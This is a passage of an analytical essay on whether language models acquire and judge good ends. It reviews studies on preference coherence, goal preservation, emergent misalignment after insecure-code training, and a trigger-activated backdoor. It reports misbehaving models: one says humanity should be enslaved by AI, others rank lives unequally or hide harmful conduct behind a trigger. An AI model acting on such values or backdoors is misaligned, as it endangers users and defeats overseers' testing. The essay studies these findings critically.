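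Heylighen adds that an agent without such filters could hardly think. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers to choose from. No computer could score them all with a utility function. An intelligent agent must ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks it uses values to decide what to ignore.

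Heylighen is right that no agent can examine every option, but the filter that narrows them need not include any concern for others. Chess programs face the number of possibilities he calculates, and they beat every human player by estimating which positions make winning more likely. The values that evolution produced aren't especially good. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and coups to an evolved instinct for dominance. His argument therefore connects intelligence only with having some values, not with having good ends.

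Heylighen's remarks on language models bear more directly on the tendency claim. These models have never had to keep themselves alive, so in his terms they lack inherent values and have only acquired preferences, which they picked up from the people whose texts they learned to continue. After the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to write "morally wrong" than "OK". If asked to design a highly efficient paperclip factory, it would look for materials and machinery, and Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh at zero.

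Heylighen derives this claim from how the models work and reports no experiment. Most people who have used such models will find it believable, but "zero" is too strong. People have also written many crime novels, and the Marquis de Sade's works are widely available, so speeches like those in his *Juliette* are a plausible continuation in the right context. A model that has learned human values from text has learned the bad ones too, and which values it acts on depends on the context and its later training.

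### How coherent the preferences of models are

Heylighen doubts that anyone could reduce a language model's values to a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that the larger a model is, the more it behaves as if it had one. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which outcome the model would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the choice.

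They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same way, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

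As models got larger, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

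Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of larger models resembled one another more closely, probably because the models had learned from much the same texts. This similarity would be surprising if present methods paired capability with ends at random. But the models didn't converge on preferences that most people would call good. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models generally disfavored outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions.

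The figures about lives come from asking which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could answer as though comparing two pieces of good news. The researchers also note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's population if asked outright. So a model's account of its ends can differ from the pattern of its choices, and neither necessarily shows whom it would save.

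One test by Mazeika and colleagues resembles goal preservation. They asked models to rank futures in which the model had come to prefer an outcome it now ranked lower. The larger the model, the lower it ranked futures in which its strongest preferences had reversed. However, the researchers say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. In 2025, other researchers tested whether 25 models would act to keep their present values, and only a few did.

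Anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers, so a good fit may mean little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences stay consistent when the options change, in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and ordered seven versions of each from least to most worth choosing. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. This gives seven win rates for each statement, and the model passes if they never fall as the versions get better.

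Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The same models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they saw both side by side. A model could therefore recognise that the fifth version was better than the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often against the same rival.

Nor did coherence simply grow with size. Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without a stage of written reasoning before the answer:

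| Version of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped most models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the people who wrote their training texts disagree.

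The test is harsh in that a single small dip counts as a failure. On a looser measure, most of the curves were close to a steadily rising or falling line. But the test is also lenient enough to pass a model that never chose any of the seven versions, because its win rates would all be zero and so would never fall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to the differences between versions.

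*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), which gave models moral dilemmas that grow more complex at each step, also concludes that models don't rely on stable moral principles and that their preferences come from imitation driven by context. If so, current models' ends are less fixed than the theory of goal preservation assumes. Even if their preferences were perfectly coherent, that would establish only that they are consistent, not that the ends are worth pursuing.

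### Whether models work for what they prefer

A preference that never affects what a model does is hardly an end. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and it predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese as competition entries. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, and this was either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. A panel of three models compared the two entries without seeing what the prompts had promised.

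Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Zhou and Ackerman checked that the models could have done better and that the judges would have noticed. When a prompt stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, the model's entry won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. Without these comparisons, the main result might only have meant that the models were already performing as well as they could.

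In a last comparison, entries written for a sponsor who promised to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes. So models do seem to write worse for some ends, even though their detailed rankings of religions and nationalities have no such effect. The experiment doesn't prove that the rankings are empty, since a conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard for both. But it does show that nobody should infer what a model will pursue from which of two sentences it picks. The rankings in *Utility Engineering* are therefore weak evidence for or against the tendency claim.

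### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Stronger evidence comes from an unintended effect of training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on a single task, writing computer code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, but Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) reports that the retrained model did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it replied that humanity should be enslaved by AI, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The same thing happened with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

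Betley and colleagues had described the effect a year earlier in *Emergent Misalignment*. In a control experiment, they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad misconduct did not appear. Learning to write flawed code was evidently not enough to cause it. Something about the purpose behind the code seems to have spread, such as a readiness to harm a user who had asked for help in good faith. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when its instructions contained a certain trigger, so anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

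Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that after narrow training, a model gives much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity as it read them before that training, so earlier learning seems to shape what the later training brings out. How the behaviour spreads from one task to others is still unclear.

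These results partly support both sides. Training the model to write bad code changed its other dispositions too, which wouldn't have happened if its values were like independent settings. Railton and Heylighen would expect roughly this of a system that learned its values along with everything else. But the dispositions changed for the worse, and training on one narrow task was enough to change them. That supports the method claim, at least for models as capable as GPT-4o. It doesn't show a machine with a fixed terrible end, because the altered model still answered about four in five of those questions acceptably.

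The experiment could also test Railton's prediction if researchers compared the model's mathematics and planning before and after the narrow training. If those abilities collapsed along with its concern for users, his hypothesis would gain considerable support. If they survived, ethical sensitivity would be rather easy to remove, at least in this kind of system.

In each of these cases, the trainers changed the model's dispositions, and the model did not revise its own ends. The same is true of deliberate improvements. When Mazeika and colleagues rewrote a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new situations. But the researchers, not the model, judged which preferences it should have.

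### How to tell judging an end from talking about it

Language models discuss ends well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad concludes that people can't simply assume that advanced systems would take a badly worded instruction as literally as the tomato-watering program did.

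This is a reasonable point about understanding. The model's reply looks like judging an end, because it assessed speed by a standard other than speed. But Thorstad's question already contained the objection, nothing depended on the answer, and a paperclip maximiser trying to seem harmless would have replied the same way.

Some developers now ask models to examine their own values. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it hopes they will have and is used in their training. Anthropic invites Claude to challenge anything in the document, and says it wants to know if Claude still disagrees after genuine reflection. This is close to what Korsgaard meant by reflective endorsement. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, even if Claude's own reasoning seems to favour doing so, and sets a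 few absolute limits that Claude should keep however persuasive the argument for crossing them.

These restrictions have a sensible basis, since nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model has found a sound objection or has been talked into something terrible. But they mean that the constitution asks Claude to judge its ends more than to revise them. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's approval of the constitution is weak evidence that it is right, because training on it helped produce the approval. Watson had the same worry about the citizens of *Brave New World*. Disagreement from Claude would be more informative, since training pushes against it.

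A language model that revised one of its values during a conversation would have trouble keeping the change. As Heylighen points out, training fixes the model's parameters, and conversations don't alter them. If a user convinces the model that one of its values is mistaken, the only record is the text of their exchange. Unless later conversations include that text, the model will apply its old values in them. A lasting change depends on the people who decide what to train the model on next.

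A better test than conversation would give the model a task. Suppose the hospital replaces its scheduling program with a language model and instructs it to raise the share of patients seen within 18 weeks. Testers add records to its files showing that glaucoma patients are losing their sight while they wait for follow-up appointments. Nobody mentions ethics. The testers see whether the model raises the problem unprompted, and then which patients get appointments when it has every reason to think nobody is checking.

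They would need some comparisons to interpret the result. Following Zhou and Ackerman, they could tell a second copy to protect follow-up patients, to check that the model can. Following Betley and colleagues, they could keep the schedule the same and change the reason, with records showing that another hospital has already treated the waiting patients. A model that was responding to the harm would then go back to filling the 18-week slots, while one that merely reacted to the word "glaucoma" would not. The testers should also offer a bad argument against a good end, such as a confident memo claiming that follow-up appointments are useless, because a model that drops any end when somebody objects to it hasn't judged the end either.

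Passing all this would be good evidence that the model judges the ends people give it by values it acquired in training. It is harder to test whether the model can judge those values, but testers could build on the lives-for-lives comparisons by showing a model its own exchange rates between lives of different nationalities and asking what it thinks of them. Nearly any current model would call them indefensible. The testers could then repeat the measurements in the same conversation, with new countries and differently worded choices, and add tasks in which the model divides aid. If the old ranking persisted, the model would have condemned its preference without changing it.
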